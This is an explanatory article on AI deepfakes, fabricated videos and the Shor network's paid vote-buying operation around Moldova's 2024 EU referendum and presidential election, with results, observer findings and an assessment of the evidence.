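# AI deepfakes and disinformation in Moldova's 2024 EU referendum and presidential election

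## The two votes, the main actors and the results

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted for a president and in a referendum on whether to write European Union (EU) membership into their constitution. The referendum passed by 10,564 votes out of almost 1.5 million. No presidential candidate won a majority, and President Maia Sandu beat Alexandr Stoianoglo in a runoff on 3 November. During the campaign voters saw fabricated videos of their politicians, networks of fake pages and forged official letters, and some were offered money for their votes. Investigators traced much of this to Ilan Shor, a businessman with a fraud conviction who was living in Russia.

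Moldova lies between Romania and Ukraine and belonged to the Soviet Union until 1991. Most of its people speak Romanian, a large minority speaks Russian, and a main issue in elections has long been whether the country should seek closer ties with the West or with Russia. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made that choice more urgent. Moldova applied to join the EU the next month, became a candidate in June 2022 and opened accession negotiations in June 2024. The war also brought inflation and high gas prices, which made Sandu's government much less popular.

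Transnistria, a strip of land on the east bank of the Dniester river, broke away from Moldova in the early 1990s and still hosts Russian troops. The Moldovan government does not control it, so its residents have to cross the river to vote. Gagauzia, in the south, is an autonomous region whose people are mostly Russian-speaking and of Turkic origin. Its governor, Evghenia Gutul, is an ally of Shor.

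ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), the final report of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's election observers, estimates the Moldovan diaspora at about 1.1 million people. For comparison, the entire voter register lists 3.3 million.

### Sandu, Stoianoglo and Shor

Sandu, a former World Bank official, won the presidency in 2020 on a promise to fight corruption and bring Moldova closer to the EU. Her Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) has held a majority in parliament since 2021. Stoianoglo was prosecutor general until the authorities suspended him in 2021, early in Sandu's anti-corruption drive. He was the candidate of the Party of Socialists, the largest traditional pro-Russian party.

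Shor was not on any ballot. He is notorious for a 2014 fraud in which about $1 billion, roughly an eighth of Moldova's yearly output, disappeared from three of the country's banks. A court first convicted him in 2017, when he was mayor of Orhei, a town north of Chisinau. He appealed, stayed free, won a seat in parliament in February 2019 and fled to Israel a few months later. The United States sanctioned him in October 2022 for working with Russia to destabilise Moldova. In April 2023 an appeal court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering. That June the Constitutional Court banned his party, which had won six of the 101 seats in parliament in 2021. By 2024 he was running his political operation from Moscow.

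There, on 21 April 2024, he and several allied parties founded the Victory Bloc (Pobeda in Russian, Victorie in Romanian). The Central Election Commission refused to register it in August, but the bloc campaigned anyway. It was one part of the Shor network: the parties, organisations, paid activists and online pages that Shor runs or that others run for him. Two Russian institutions served this network. Evrazia, a non-profit also spelled Evrasia or Eurasia, recruited and paid activists. Promsvyazbank, a state bank under Western sanctions, held the accounts where recruits received their money.

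What is publicly known about the network comes from a handful of investigators:

- DFRLab, the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, investigates online influence operations.
- WatchDog.md, a Moldovan civil society group and think tank, tracks disinformation and political advertising.
- The Moldovan police, with anti-corruption prosecutors, ran the criminal inquiries into payments to voters.
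- The SIS is Moldova's intelligence service.
- *Ziarul de Gardă*, a Moldovan newspaper, sent reporters undercover into the Shor network.

A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI gives a real person a face, voice or words that are not theirs. A face swap is a deepfake that puts one person's face on footage of another. "Fabricated video" is the safer term when nobody has shown that AI was used. The "chatbots" in Moldovan police reports are automated Telegram accounts that register users and hand out tasks in scripted messages, not AI conversation systems like ChatGPT. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of fake accounts that work together to mislead people about who is behind them. Impressions are the number of times an advertisement appeared on a screen, which is larger than the number of people who saw it.

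### What the referendum asked

The ballot asked voters whether they supported changing the constitution so that Moldova could join the EU. The "yes" result changed the constitution, but membership still depends on the negotiations. The Central Election Commission of Moldova's *Raport cu privire la rezultatele referendumului republican constituțional din 20 octombrie 2024* (2024) gives the text of the two changes. The preamble now affirms the European identity of the people, calls the country's European course irreversible and names EU integration as a strategic goal. A new article lets parliament approve accession by organic law and gives binding EU law priority over conflicting domestic law.

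The article matters more in practice than the preamble. An organic law needs 51 votes in parliament, while a constitutional amendment needs 67. A future pro-EU government with a slim majority could therefore complete accession without the opposition's votes, but a government that wanted to remove the goal from the constitution would need 67.

ODIHR criticised the referendum ballot for combining a general question about the EU with the verbatim text of a legal amendment and allowing only one answer to both. ODIHR thought this may have kept voters from making an informed choice.

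The referendum was valid only if at least a third of the people on the voter lists took part, so opponents could defeat it if enough of them abstained, however large the majority for "yes". In 2010, a Moldovan referendum on directly electing the president had failed because turnout was only 30%, although 88% voted in favour. Opponents in 2024 first hoped to repeat this. But in January 2024 parliament had lifted a ban on holding a referendum on the same day as an election, and a presidential race raises turnout. According to Bayr (2024), in *Observation of the presidential election (20 October and 3 November 2024)*, the report of the Council of Europe's parliamentary observers, opponents began urging a "no" vote once they saw that, with Sandu at 36% in the polls, a boycott would not stop the referendum.

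The Socialists and Stoianoglo kept to the referendum boycott. The Communists and Revival, a party in Shor's bloc, registered to campaign for "no", and 13 parties registered to campaign for "yes".

The split may have affected the referendum result. About 32,500 more people took a presidential ballot than a referendum ballot, according to ODIHR's figures, which is three times the referendum's final margin. Nobody knows how the people who declined a referendum ballot would have voted, but the referendum would have failed if they had voted "no" by two to one.

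### The results

Early press figures differ from the final ones. Reports from the first days put the "yes" share at 50.38% or 50.46%, and Ukrainska Pravda (2024) gave a margin of 13,596 votes, which Verfassungsblog (2024) still used on 1 November. The totals below come from the annex to ODIHR's final report, which reproduces the election commission's results.

| Vote | Turnout | Result | Margin |
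|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 20 October | 50.72% | Yes 749,719 (50.35%); No 739,155 (49.65%) | 10,564 |
| President, first round, 20 October | 51.68% | Sandu 656,852 (42.49%); Stoianoglo 401,215 (25.95%) | 255,637 |
| President, runoff, 3 November | 54.3% | Sandu 930,139 (55.35%); Stoianoglo 750,430 (44.65%) | 179,709 |

Nine other candidates shared the rest of the first-round vote. Renato Usatîi, a populist, came third with 13.79%.

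Voters inside Moldova rejected the amendment, with only about 45% voting "yes", compared with almost 77% of those who voted abroad, according to the Wilson Center. "No" led by some 115,600 votes at home, and "yes" led by some 126,200 abroad. In Gagauzia, 94.84% voted "no", according to Unghiul's *Referendumul a trecut vectorul european va fi inclus in constitutie*, and the "no" share at the polling stations for Transnistria was above 60%. In Chisinau, 56% voted "yes".

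The runoff divided voters along the same lines. According to Bayr, Stoianoglo won 51.2% of the vote inside the country and 97.4% in Gagauzia. More than four fifths of a record 328,855 voters abroad chose Sandu, and her opponents have called her the president of the diaspora ever since.

A stronger version of that charge concerns Russia. The election commission had planned five polling stations there but opened two, both in Moscow, after the foreign ministry advised against the others on security grounds. *Presidential Elections and Republican Constitutional Referendum*, by Promo-LEX, Moldova's largest group of domestic observers, criticised the ministry for this and called security a pretext. Unlike voters in western Europe, who strongly favoured "yes", those in Russia cast 6,883 votes for "no" and 700 for "yes", according to Radio Moldova's *Moldova referendum*.

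The complaint about the missing stations is fair as a matter of access, but it is a weak argument that "no" really won. The commission destroyed the 13,000 referendum ballots it had printed for those stations. If voters had used every one and divided as they did in Moscow, "no" would have gained about 10,600 votes, almost exactly the margin. But the missing stations would have been in three smaller cities, and the two Moscow stations together drew about 7,600 valid votes.

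A legal dispute remained over whether invalid ballots count towards the total. Under the electoral code, a referendum passes if a majority of the voters who took part supported it, and 42,518 of those voters had cast invalid ballots. "Yes" had 50.35% of valid ballots but 48.96% of all ballots. On 31 October the Constitutional Court ruled that only valid votes count, and it certified the result. Two of the six judges dissented. One would have confirmed the figures but declared neither option approved, and the other would have refused to validate the referendum. The majority's reading has precedent, since the court had written in 2019 that valid votes decide a referendum, and the commission counts every election that way. But the code is badly drafted on this point, and ODIHR recommended that parliament review it. The Socialists had announced the day before the ruling that they did not recognise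 the outcome. The amendment took effect on 5 November, when the official gazette published the decision.

### The observers' verdicts

ODIHR's final assessment, published on 14 March 2025, praised the organisation of both votes. Observers rated the voting positively in 99% of the 1,202 polling stations they visited on 20 October and saw direct signs of vote-buying at only two. But ODIHR also found credible evidence of foreign interference, including illicit money for voters, and said that this interference and active disinformation had marred the campaign. These findings are compatible, since someone paid through a phone looks like any other voter in the queue. Bayr points out that observers who move from station to station get a good picture of how officials run an election but are poorly placed to detect fraud.

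ODIHR's other criticisms concern Sandu's side. Before the first round she received more television coverage than any rival, and broadcasters did not clearly separate the president from the candidate. Before the runoff the two candidates had about equal airtime, but the tone favoured her on all four channels ODIHR monitored. The government spent an estimated €515,000 on a campaign about the benefits of EU membership while PAS campaigned for "yes". Ministers promoted state programmes and Sandu together, and eleven days before the vote the government announced a one-off €120 payment to pensioners. Promo-LEX counted 282 cases of misused public resources over the whole election.

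The referendum and the presidential election were held on the same day, and parties that took part in both could spend up to two separate limits. Critics, some of them pro-EU, said that Sandu had called the referendum to help her re-election. ODIHR noted that no international standard forbids holding the two votes together, but it objected that parliament had not adjusted the campaign rules for a joint vote.

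In a statement of 6 November, Moldova's Civic Coalition for Free and Fair Elections (2024), a network of non-governmental organisations that includes Promo-LEX, called the votes "only partially free and partially fair", chiefly because of outside interference, illegal campaign money and voter bribery. It also faulted the authorities for reacting late to methods they already knew from the 2023 local elections.

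None of these bodies said that the interference had changed a result, and no court examined the question in depth. When the Constitutional Court confirmed Sandu's victory on 28 November, it described voter corruption on an "unprecedented scale" but found that violations had not affected the results. ODIHR criticised the procedure because the lower courts treated the totals as a matter of arithmetic and declined to examine the complaints behind them, while the Constitutional Court considers only violations that the commission or another court has already established.

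The Moldovan authorities blame Russia and pro-Russian politicians for the interference. The Civic Coalition also names Russia, and Bayr writes that the interference was mostly on Russia's behalf. The EU spoke of interference by Russia and its proxies. ODIHR states that there was foreign interference, but attributes the claim that it came from Russia to the authorities and others its observers interviewed.

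The Kremlin denies all the accusations. According to Michigan Public (2024), it countered that European promises of investment were the more direct attempt to sway the vote. The EU had announced €1.8 billion for Moldova ten days before the vote, and the Moldovan opposition also criticised the timing. However, the EU's offer was public and made to a government, unlike secret payments to individual voters. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, also questioned the count because of a late surge of pro-EU ballots. The order of counting explains the surge. When 85% of polling stations had reported, nearly all of them inside Moldova, "yes" stood at just over 45%, and the stations abroad reported last. Promo-LEX's parallel count of both votes matched the official results.

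## Deepfake videos of President Sandu and other officials

The three best-documented deepfakes from the year before the referendum all targeted Sandu. One ran as a paid advertisement before the local elections of November 2023, another appeared on Telegram that December, and the third spread on Telegram in the last days before the October 2024 vote. A video that seemed to show a government minister in a sauna also came out in October 2024, but nobody has shown that its makers used AI. The cost and approximate audience size are known only for the advertisement.

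### The resignation video of November 2023

On 3 November 2023, two days before the local elections, several Facebook pages published two deepfakes in which Sandu seemed to resign and endorse a party linked to Shor, according to Balkan Insight's *Moldova Dismisses Deepfake Video Targeting President Sandu* (2023). The better-documented version imitated a news bulletin. Elena Băncilă, a presenter on the public channel Moldova 1, introduced a message from the president, and then a woman in black with her head covered spoke. The video was a face swap in which the makers replaced a real woman's face and voice with Sandu's, as Radio Moldova's *A new deepfake with Maia Sandu on social networks* explains.

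*Big Tech and the Weaponization of Misogyny in Moldova's Online Ecosystem* (2024), by #ShePersisted, an organisation that studies online attacks on women in politics, gives the fullest description of the video. The presenter's introduction was genuine footage from the station's archive. The woman wore an abaya and hijab and asked people to vote for the Chisinau mayoral candidate from Revival, a party allied with Shor.

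A Facebook page called Friendly Moldova ran the video as a paid advertisement. Its owners had registered the page in May 2023 under a name made up of phrases like "Innovative Ideas" and "Science Fiction & Fantasy", and had renamed it six weeks before the local elections. The page belonged to a large network of anonymous pages that advertised for Shor.

Radio Moldova reported that the advertisement cost €2,000 to €2,500 and that more than a million Facebook and Instagram users saw it. Atanasova and Rusu (2024), in *Profiting from Propaganda*, a joint investigation by the non-profit Reset.Tech and WatchDog.md, put the total spending on several advertisements with Sandu deepfakes at over €3,000. Both figures probably come from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive that gives a price range for each advertisement. Atanasova and Rusu added up the top ends of those ranges, so the true total may be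 a little lower.

The audience figure needs more caution because the Ad Library counts impressions, not people. Facebook had only about 1.3 million users in Moldova, so the advertisement more likely appeared over a million times to a smaller number of people, though nobody has published how many. It cost about a quarter of a cent per impression or less, and was a small part of the wider advertising campaign for Shor, which had a budget of €190,000 to €300,000 over 18 months.

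The presidency asked Meta to take the video down. Irina Gotișan-Sotnic, an adviser to Sandu, blamed "a criminal group in the interest of a foreign state". The advertisements stayed up for days before Meta removed them.

The evidence for a link to Shor is circumstantial but fairly strong. In the deepfake, Sandu appeared to endorse a party allied with Shor, and Friendly Moldova also spent about €1,000 to promote a clip of him. But the pages were anonymous and the source of their money was unclear, so the evidence does not show who made the video or whether anyone in Russia ordered it.

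### The mock New Year address and the rose-hip rumour

The next video appeared on 29 December 2023, two days before Sandu was due to give her traditional New Year speech. It came from a Telegram channel called "Sandu Oficial", which was one day old and was not connected to her office. In the video, the fake Sandu wished Moldovans a happy New Year, joked about their falling standard of living and asked them to vote for her in the next presidential election. She also called the United States and the philanthropist George Soros "sponsors" of Moldova's leaders.

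Radio Moldova wrote that an actress played Sandu for laughs, while the presidency said that the makers had falsified both image and sound. The video seems closer to hostile satire than to a forgery meant to pass as a real speech. Several Telegram channels aimed mainly at Russian speakers shared it, but none of the reports gives a view count. The presidency denied the statements the same day and described the video as part of a "hybrid war against Moldova", but did not identify the makers.

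"Sandu Oficial" stayed active. According to #ShePersisted, it posted about once a week at first, often with a new deepfake of Sandu, and later several times a week. Facebook advertisements then showed the videos to people who did not follow the channel.

Reports from the time do not support an account of the December video that has since become popular. Moldova Live's *Moldova struggles to break free from the grip of Russia's AI-fueled disinformation* retells a 2024 Politico report in which a deepfake showed Sandu banning the picking of rose hips, supposedly to protect the environment. Moldovans use rose hips for a winter tea. Neither Balkan Insight nor Radio Moldova mentions them in describing the video.

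Sandu did mention rose hips that week, but as the subject of a rumour. Rusica's *Maia Sandu*, an article for Radio Moldova, quotes a post in which Sandu complained of "tricked video images" and disinformation, then said villagers had told her about the latest lie, a ban on picking rose hips. Politico probably merged the rumour with the video, since both circulated in the same few days. There could also have been a second video, or a line about rose hips that the early reports left out, but no one has produced either.

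### Two videos in October 2024

The one well-documented deepfake of Sandu from the last days of the referendum campaign appeared on 16 and 17 October 2024. Koldomasov and Pylypenko, analysts at the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, found identical copies in at least three pro-Russian Telegram channels: "Gagauz Republic", "Prydnestrovets" and "112.md — Moldova News 24/7". The two-minute video had a Romanian soundtrack and posed as an advertisement for Sandu's campaign. According to Koldomasov and Pylypenko, the fake Sandu confessed that the EU would not accept Moldova even in 30 years and that the country would be "next" once the war in Ukraine ended. She added that she would have to ban independent media and prosecute her opponents if she stayed in office.

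A longer extract appears in *Republic of Moldova before elections* (2024), a bulletin from the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers. In it the fake Sandu says that she is following the same policy as Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky, on orders from the West. She promises to ban the Moldovan Orthodox Church, destroy agriculture and take on loans that the country cannot repay. In the speech she confesses to most of the campaign's pro-Russian accusations.

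It ends by urging people to vote for any candidate except Sandu and not to vote for "this fake Euro-referendum". Koldomasov and Pylypenko interpret the line about the referendum in one place as a call to vote "no" and in another as an attempt to lower turnout. Both readings are possible, and Sandu's opponents were divided between voting "no" and boycotting the referendum.

EDMO judged the clip visibly fake to a trained eye, but the people who circulated it asked viewers to send it to all their contacts whether it was fake or not. Neither account gives view counts or a cost, or identifies the makers. Pro-Russian channels spread the video, but that is not evidence of who produced it.

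The sauna video came out around 1 October. A Telegram channel posted images of a man who resembled Dumitru Alaiba, the minister of economic development and digitalisation, with female company and bottles of alcohol, and accused him of taking drugs. IPN's *Poor quality fakes, Minister Alaiba about images showing him in sauna* reported that Alaiba called the images "poor quality fakes" and blamed supporters of the Kremlin. Prime Minister Dorin Recean called the people behind them "degenerates" and said that Alaiba had started civil and criminal proceedings.

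Alaiba cited the video's timing as evidence of the Kremlin's involvement. Stoianoglo had just confirmed that he was also a Romanian citizen, and in Agora's *Poorly made fakes* (2024) Alaiba argues that the video was meant to distract from that news. Moldovan law allows a president to hold two citizenships, but the story was awkward for Stoianoglo because he wanted to restrict the country's highest offices to people with only Moldovan citizenship. The timing is consistent with Alaiba's theory, but also with an ordinary campaign smear.

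No published forensic finding shows that AI was used in the sauna video. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 841*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, calls the clip only "purportedly" AI-manipulated and relies on three news reports, none of which cites a technical test. One of them, The New York Times' *Moscow Roils a Country on the Edge of Europe and Russia* (2024), mentions that Microsoft had tracked AI-generated images and videos in a Russian campaign against Moldova, but Microsoft's finding concerned the campaign as a whole. A lookalike or conventional editing could also have produced such a clip. Even the claim that the video is fabricated rests on the denials of Alaiba and his colleagues, so the video should not count as a documented deepfake.

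There is no known fabricated video of Stoianoglo from the campaign, but the groups that monitored the election mostly looked for pro-Russian disinformation and were less likely to notice a fake aimed at him.

### A prank call and hired celebrities

In October 2022 two Russian pranksters, known for hoax calls to public figures, released a video of a conversation with Sandu in which they posed as Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal. The conversation covered whether Moldova might mobilise its army if the war spread. The presidency said that Sandu's statements in the video were not authentic and called the video a "deepfake manipulation" and "an image and sound trick", according to IPN's *Presidential administration denies authenticity of alleged discussion of President Sandu*.

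The presidency's statement, as IPN reported it, contained no technical evidence. Balkan Insight describes a simpler deception, in which the callers lied about who they were and Sandu talked to them. They may have edited her answers, but that would not require AI.

Several European mayors had made a similar claim a few months earlier, after video calls with a man posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Franziska Giffey, then mayor of Berlin, said she had spoken to a deepfake. Fortune (2022) reported that the journalist Daniel Laufer examined published images of the call and concluded that she probably had not. It is more comfortable for a politician to blame a deepfake than to admit being fooled by a person, so an official's use of the word is weak evidence that AI was involved.

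In a video from September 2023, seven American entertainers, including Lindsay Lohan, Dolph Lundgren and the rapper Xzibit, greeted Sandu warmly and then called in Russian for Moldovans to "bring down Sandu". Victoria Olari of DFRLab concluded in *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova's president* that the video did not appear to be a deepfake. All seven were on Cameo, a website where customers pay celebrities to record personal messages. They read the Russian syllable by syllable, apparently from a phonetic script, and probably did not know what they were saying. The makers then added misleading subtitles and the logo of TV8, an independent Moldovan channel that had never shown the video.

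The video first appeared on a TikTok account that mostly posted clips from pro-Kremlin talk shows, then on a Telegram channel with 490 subscribers, and then on larger channels. DFRLab counted over 85,000 views on a group of pro-Russian Moldovan channels, 192,000 on a Russian channel that supports the war in Ukraine, and 90,000 on another. Two channels in the Moldovan group were called "Gagauz Republic" and "Prydnestrovets", and Telegram channels with those names carried the deepfake of October 2024. By then these channels already had an audience for videos against Sandu, whether made with AI or not.

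### Attacks on Sandu as a woman

#ShePersisted places the hijab video within a longer campaign of abuse. Its researchers collected 6,264 Facebook posts with gendered attacks from January 2020 to December 2023 and found that 5,650 of them, or 90%, were aimed at Sandu. Lilia Zaharia, who coordinates the Moldovan fact-checking project StopFals, told them that one common claim was that a woman could not lead a country with a war near its border. Some of the most active attackers were openly pro-Russian or had links to Russia. A fake account called "Vera Krilova" passed their posts into Facebook groups for Russian-speaking Moldovans and for the diaspora.

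The 90% figure shows how heavily these attacks concentrated on Sandu, but she was also by far the most prominent woman in Moldovan politics. The researchers selected posts for their gendered language, so their count does not show what share of all attacks on her used it. They also count the claim that foreign sponsors control Sandu as a gendered theme, which is debatable because the accusation is not made only against women. Koldomasov and Pylypenko found that pro-Russian channels also portrayed pro-European voters in general as puppets of the West around the time of the referendum.

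### Whether viewers believed the videos

No known published study has measured how many Moldovans believed any of these videos. The closest evidence is a nationally representative survey from March 2024 in the #ShePersisted report, in which 68% of respondents called deepfake images on social media a serious problem and 46% were very concerned about them. After hearing how Shor had promoted the hijab video, 48% agreed that social media needed regulation for the sake of democracy. These answers don't show whether respondents had seen a deepfake or believed one. The survey also seems to have changed respondents' opinions, as the share concerned about how social media portrays women rose from 52% at the start of the questionnaire to 76% at the end.

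The same survey gives some reason to doubt that the videos persuaded many people. Only a third of respondents thought most or all of what they saw on social media was true, and a majority thought most or all of it was lies. However, people who distrust social media in general can still believe a particular fake video, and their distrust can also make them doubt a genuine one.

Thousands of people liked or commented on the hijab video, and over a thousand shared it. These numbers show interest but not necessarily belief, since people also share things they find funny or outrageous. The best anecdotal evidence that people believed such videos comes from an interview in the summer of 2025, in which Sandu said that many well-informed people, including some whose job was to fight disinformation, had fallen for an AI-generated video of an official.

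### More fakes and better evidence in 2025

Sandu seems to have meant a video of Angelica Caraman, the head of the Central Election Commission, which circulated before the parliamentary elections of September 2025. In the video, Caraman appeared to say that French intervention in Moldova's elections would not count as foreign interference because the country was about to join the EU. The commission denied that she had said this. Radio Moldova's *AI deepfakes target Moldova elections amid Russian influence* reports that Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of the Russian foreign ministry, had promoted the video. This links a Russian official to the video's spread more directly than any known evidence does for the deepfakes of 2023 and 2024, but it does not show who made the video.

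StopFals traced the images to a real television appearance by Caraman in May, according to Albasat's *False announcement circulated on networks with the image of the CEC chief*. Another deepfake altered a speech that Sandu gave on 29 August 2025 to make her seem to call Georgia a "Russian colony". Georgian fact-checkers used detection software that scored the audio 91–99% for AI manipulation, Detector Media reported. Such tools can be wrong, but the original speech was available for comparison. Sandu's clothes and the background were the same in both videos, and she did not mention Georgia in the real speech.

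Deepfakes continued to run as paid advertisements, including one on Facebook and YouTube in early September that showed Recean giving false information about energy tariffs. Moldpres' *Beware of deepfakes* reported that the government's spokesman, Daniel Vodă, told people to check official channels and to look for stiff expressions and lips that did not match the voice. Nobody has publicly identified the buyer. The motive may not have been political, since Moldovan police had warned in 2023 about investment scams that used doctored videos of officials.

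A Russian-language music video, which was not meant to look real, showed Sandu rapping about her failures and Moldova's slow progress towards the EU. According to The Insider's *Kremlin bot network Matryoshka spreads first fake video made with Luma AI*, the detection tool Hive Moderation identified the images as made with Luma AI, a commercial American video generator. A human probably recorded the song. Bot Blocker, a group that tracks Russian bots, found the video on X, where the Matryoshka network had posted it from several accounts at once.

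*Russia's Latest Target* (Maitland, Roache and Lee, 2025), a study for the news-rating company NewsGuard, counted 39 false claims about Moldova from the Matryoshka network in three months, after none in the whole previous year. The network's output in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what voters saw before the 2024 referendum.

On TikTok, producers began to use AI to make short videos in bulk instead of a few carefully staged ones. EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* covers 100 accounts and 2,000 videos, many of which used synthetic voices to repeat familiar claims about foreign control of the elections. Quality control was poor. CJI's *AI-Generated Fakes on TikTok* describes a clip in which the AI voice was supposed to warn that 800 NATO soldiers were about to arrive in Moldova but said "800 Spartans" instead. The page behind the clip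 had been producing videos since the 2024 presidential election.

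## How the Shor network recruited and paid voters

The Moldovan police estimate that the Shor network sent $39 million from Russia to people in Moldova in September and October 2024 alone. Advertising the known Sandu deepfakes, by comparison, cost a few thousand euros. In return for the money, the recipients were supposed to vote "no" in the referendum, vote for a candidate the network would name later, and recruit others.

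### The "STOP UE" chatbot

On 29 September 2024, three weeks before the referendum, Shor launched a Telegram chatbot called "STOP UE" ("Stop EU") and invited Moldovans to become paid "ambassadors" against EU membership. DFRLab's *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (2024) describes how people signed up. The bot asked for a phone number and location data, then a photograph of an identity document, then a facial scan to verify the user's identity. Users who accepted the terms of use, under which posts "must not contradict the laws of the Russian Federation", became "volunteers" for Evrazia. A few days later, they received a message saying that Promsvyazbank had opened an account in their name, and the network could start paying them for completed tasks.

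The bot offered these rates:

- 500 lei ($28) for registering
- 2,000 lei ($110) for "minimal tasks"
- 150 lei ($8) for each Facebook post, for up to ten posts a month
- 5,000 lei ($280) if most people at the user's polling station voted against EU membership and for Shor's presidential candidate, whom the bot did not name

An ambassador who earned every available payment in one month would have received 9,000 lei, or about $500. More than half of that was a bonus that depended on how other people voted. Shor could not see anyone's ballot, but he could use the public results for each polling station to check whether he owed the bonus. Nobody has shown that he ever paid it.

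The bot assured users that the work was not electoral corruption and that a team of lawyers would support them. It also warned them not to talk to the police without one of those lawyers and never to hand over their phones.

"STOP UE" was the newest of many such bots. The network already had local ones for a Chisinau neighbourhood, the northern city of Balti and Gagauzia. On 10 October Telegram blocked 95 chatbots and 15 channels linked to the Victory Bloc. According to *Telegram blocked a number of pro-Russian channels in Moldova* (Shostal, 2024), the channels included those of Shor, Gutul, Evrazia and Marina Tauber, the bloc's secretary general. Visitors to the blocked channels saw a notice that the channel had violated local laws.

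"STOP UE" stayed online, and the network sent users of the blocked bots there. Facebook advertisements also promoted it, and in the last days before the vote it grew from 16,000 users to more than 20,000. Shor claimed "over 800,000 patriots", which would have been about a quarter of all registered voters and more than the number who voted "no".

The "STOP UE" bot also launched too late to account for most of the payments. Police counted 130,000 people involved in September, and the bot existed for only the last two days of that month. Most recruits must have joined through the older bots and the people who ran them.

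### The organisation behind the bots

The most detailed description of that organisation is SIS's *Fraudele electorale constatate în cadrul alegerilor prezidențiale și a referendumului republican* (2024), which the intelligence service presented to parliament in December. According to the SIS, Shor ran a command centre in Moscow under the protection and control of the Russian authorities, including the FSB security service. The centre had departments for political strategy, organisation, finance and logistics. Political consultants from United Russia, Russia's ruling party, coordinated the Victory Bloc, and three call centres in Moscow kept in touch with local branches, activists and supporters.

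An office in Chisinau handled legal matters and publicity and trained more than 100 speakers. Below it, the network had 119 territorial branches, over 1,900 local cells, 33,000 activists and 84,000 "sympathisers". Each activist had to sign up five to ten people who would vote for a chosen candidate for money. Activists were paid 2,000 lei a month, rising to 3,000 in October.

Šlerka (2025), in *Intelligence Report Exposes Russian Meddling in Moldova's EU Vote*, treats the 84,000 sympathisers as votes that the network secured, but the SIS counted people on the network's lists and does not say how they voted.

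Evrazia, founded in Moscow in April 2024, supplied the contracts and much of the money. Its director, Nelli Parutenco, used to be the accountant of Shor's banned party, and Shor sits on its council. Aliona Arshinova, a United Russia member of the Russian parliament, chairs the council. The SIS has published little evidence of the FSB's role, but Arshinova's position is publicly documented, and it seems unlikely that a state bank could have opened so many accounts for Moldovans without official approval.

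Evrazia paid activists, and from the spring of 2024 the network also used Russian Mir bank cards to send supplements to pensioners and public officials in Gagauzia, Taraclia and Orhei, where Shor's allies ran the local administrations. In August and September about 500 Orthodox priests and parishioners travelled to Moscow, where the organisers offered the clergy contracts with Evrazia and promised them $1,000 on their return. In June, 115 young Moldovans went to Moscow under cover of Evrazia's projects and trained to confront police at protests. Some later trained at a camp in Bosnia and Herzegovina to fly drones and make incendiary devices.

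Recipients had difficulty getting their money out because the authorities had blocked Promsvyazbank's website in Moldova. Some used a VPN, which hides a user's location, or withdrew cash through banks in Transnistria. Others relied on relatives in Russia or on middlemen. Activists who could do none of these got cash from their local branch leader, who kept at least half, according to the SIS.

### Inside the network

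Two reporters from *Ziarul de Gardă*, Măriuța Nistor and Natalia Zaharescu, joined the network under false names, carrying hidden cameras. Their four-month investigation confirms much of the SIS's description of the network, from the perspective of its low-ranking members. The European Press Prize has an English account of the investigation.

Nistor started in June at a protest outside a Chisinau court where Shor's allies were on trial. A protester told her people came because the organisers paid them. He introduced her to Raisa, who led a group in the village of Dobrogea and would accept only people registered as living there. The newspaper made Nistor a fake identity card with image-editing software. On 6 August Promsvyazbank opened an account for the invented woman on the card, although Nistor had not applied for one.

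The next day she watched activists, most of them elderly, bring their phones and identity cards to a meeting and register through a chatbot. When a visiting organiser, Alexandru, complained that they were only there for the money, Raisa told him that of course they were.

Nistor's first payment, 15,000 roubles or about 2,700 lei, arrived on 26 August. A middleman moved it through several accounts, and 2,300 lei remained after fees. Raisa kept 1,000 lei because, she said, Nistor had barely worked. Nistor received 1,300 lei, or 48% of the original payment, which fits the SIS's account of the branch leaders' cut. A second payment of 15,000 roubles arrived on 4 October.

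Zaharescu joined in September at a Victory Bloc office in Chisinau, where staff told activists to register at least ten people each. She received 400 lei for attending a meeting with the presidential candidate Vasile Tarlev. A man who had brought nine others got about 4,000 lei.

The network waited until the last day, 19 October, to say whom to vote for. Zaharescu's group leader, Ana Ivanovna, told her to vote for Victoria Furtună, who was officially an independent. Her recruiter named Tarlev as a fallback if Furtună dropped out, and said that the "no" vote in the referendum mattered most. On election day, Ana Ivanovna wanted to know by 3:45 pm how many of each activist's supporters had voted. Before the runoff, a caller from the bloc's central office told Zaharescu that Shor's new instruction was to vote for anyone but Sandu. That left only Stoianoglo, whose representative denied any connection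 with the network.

### How many people and how much money

Officials gave very different figures over the following months, partly because they were counting different things.

| Date | Source | Money | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2024 | Police chief Viorel Cernăuțeanu | Over $15 million in September | 130,000 | About $115 |
| After the vote of 20 October | President Sandu | None given | Up to 300,000 votes targeted | Not calculable |
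| 24–25 October 2024 | Cernăuțeanu | $39 million in September and October | About 138,000 | About $283 |
| December 2024 | SIS | No total | 100,000–130,000, with a target of over 300,000 | Not calculable |
| April 2025 | Prime Minister Recean | Nearly €200 million | None given | Not calculable |

The $39 million is the $15 million from September plus $24 million from October. The number of people paid rose by only about 8,000 between the two police counts, so most of the October money probably went to people who had already been paid.

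News outlets disagree about what the 138,000 refers to. Radio Moldova's *Moldova investigates $39 million in electoral corruption* calls them transfers, and Espreso, a Ukrainian outlet, calls them registered phone numbers. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia-based oligarch funneled $39 million into vote-buying scheme in Moldova*, 138,000 citizens received about a million transfers. That version is the most plausible because it gives an average of about $39 per transfer and seven transfers per person. With only 138,000 transfers, the average would be $283, far more than most recruits reportedly received.

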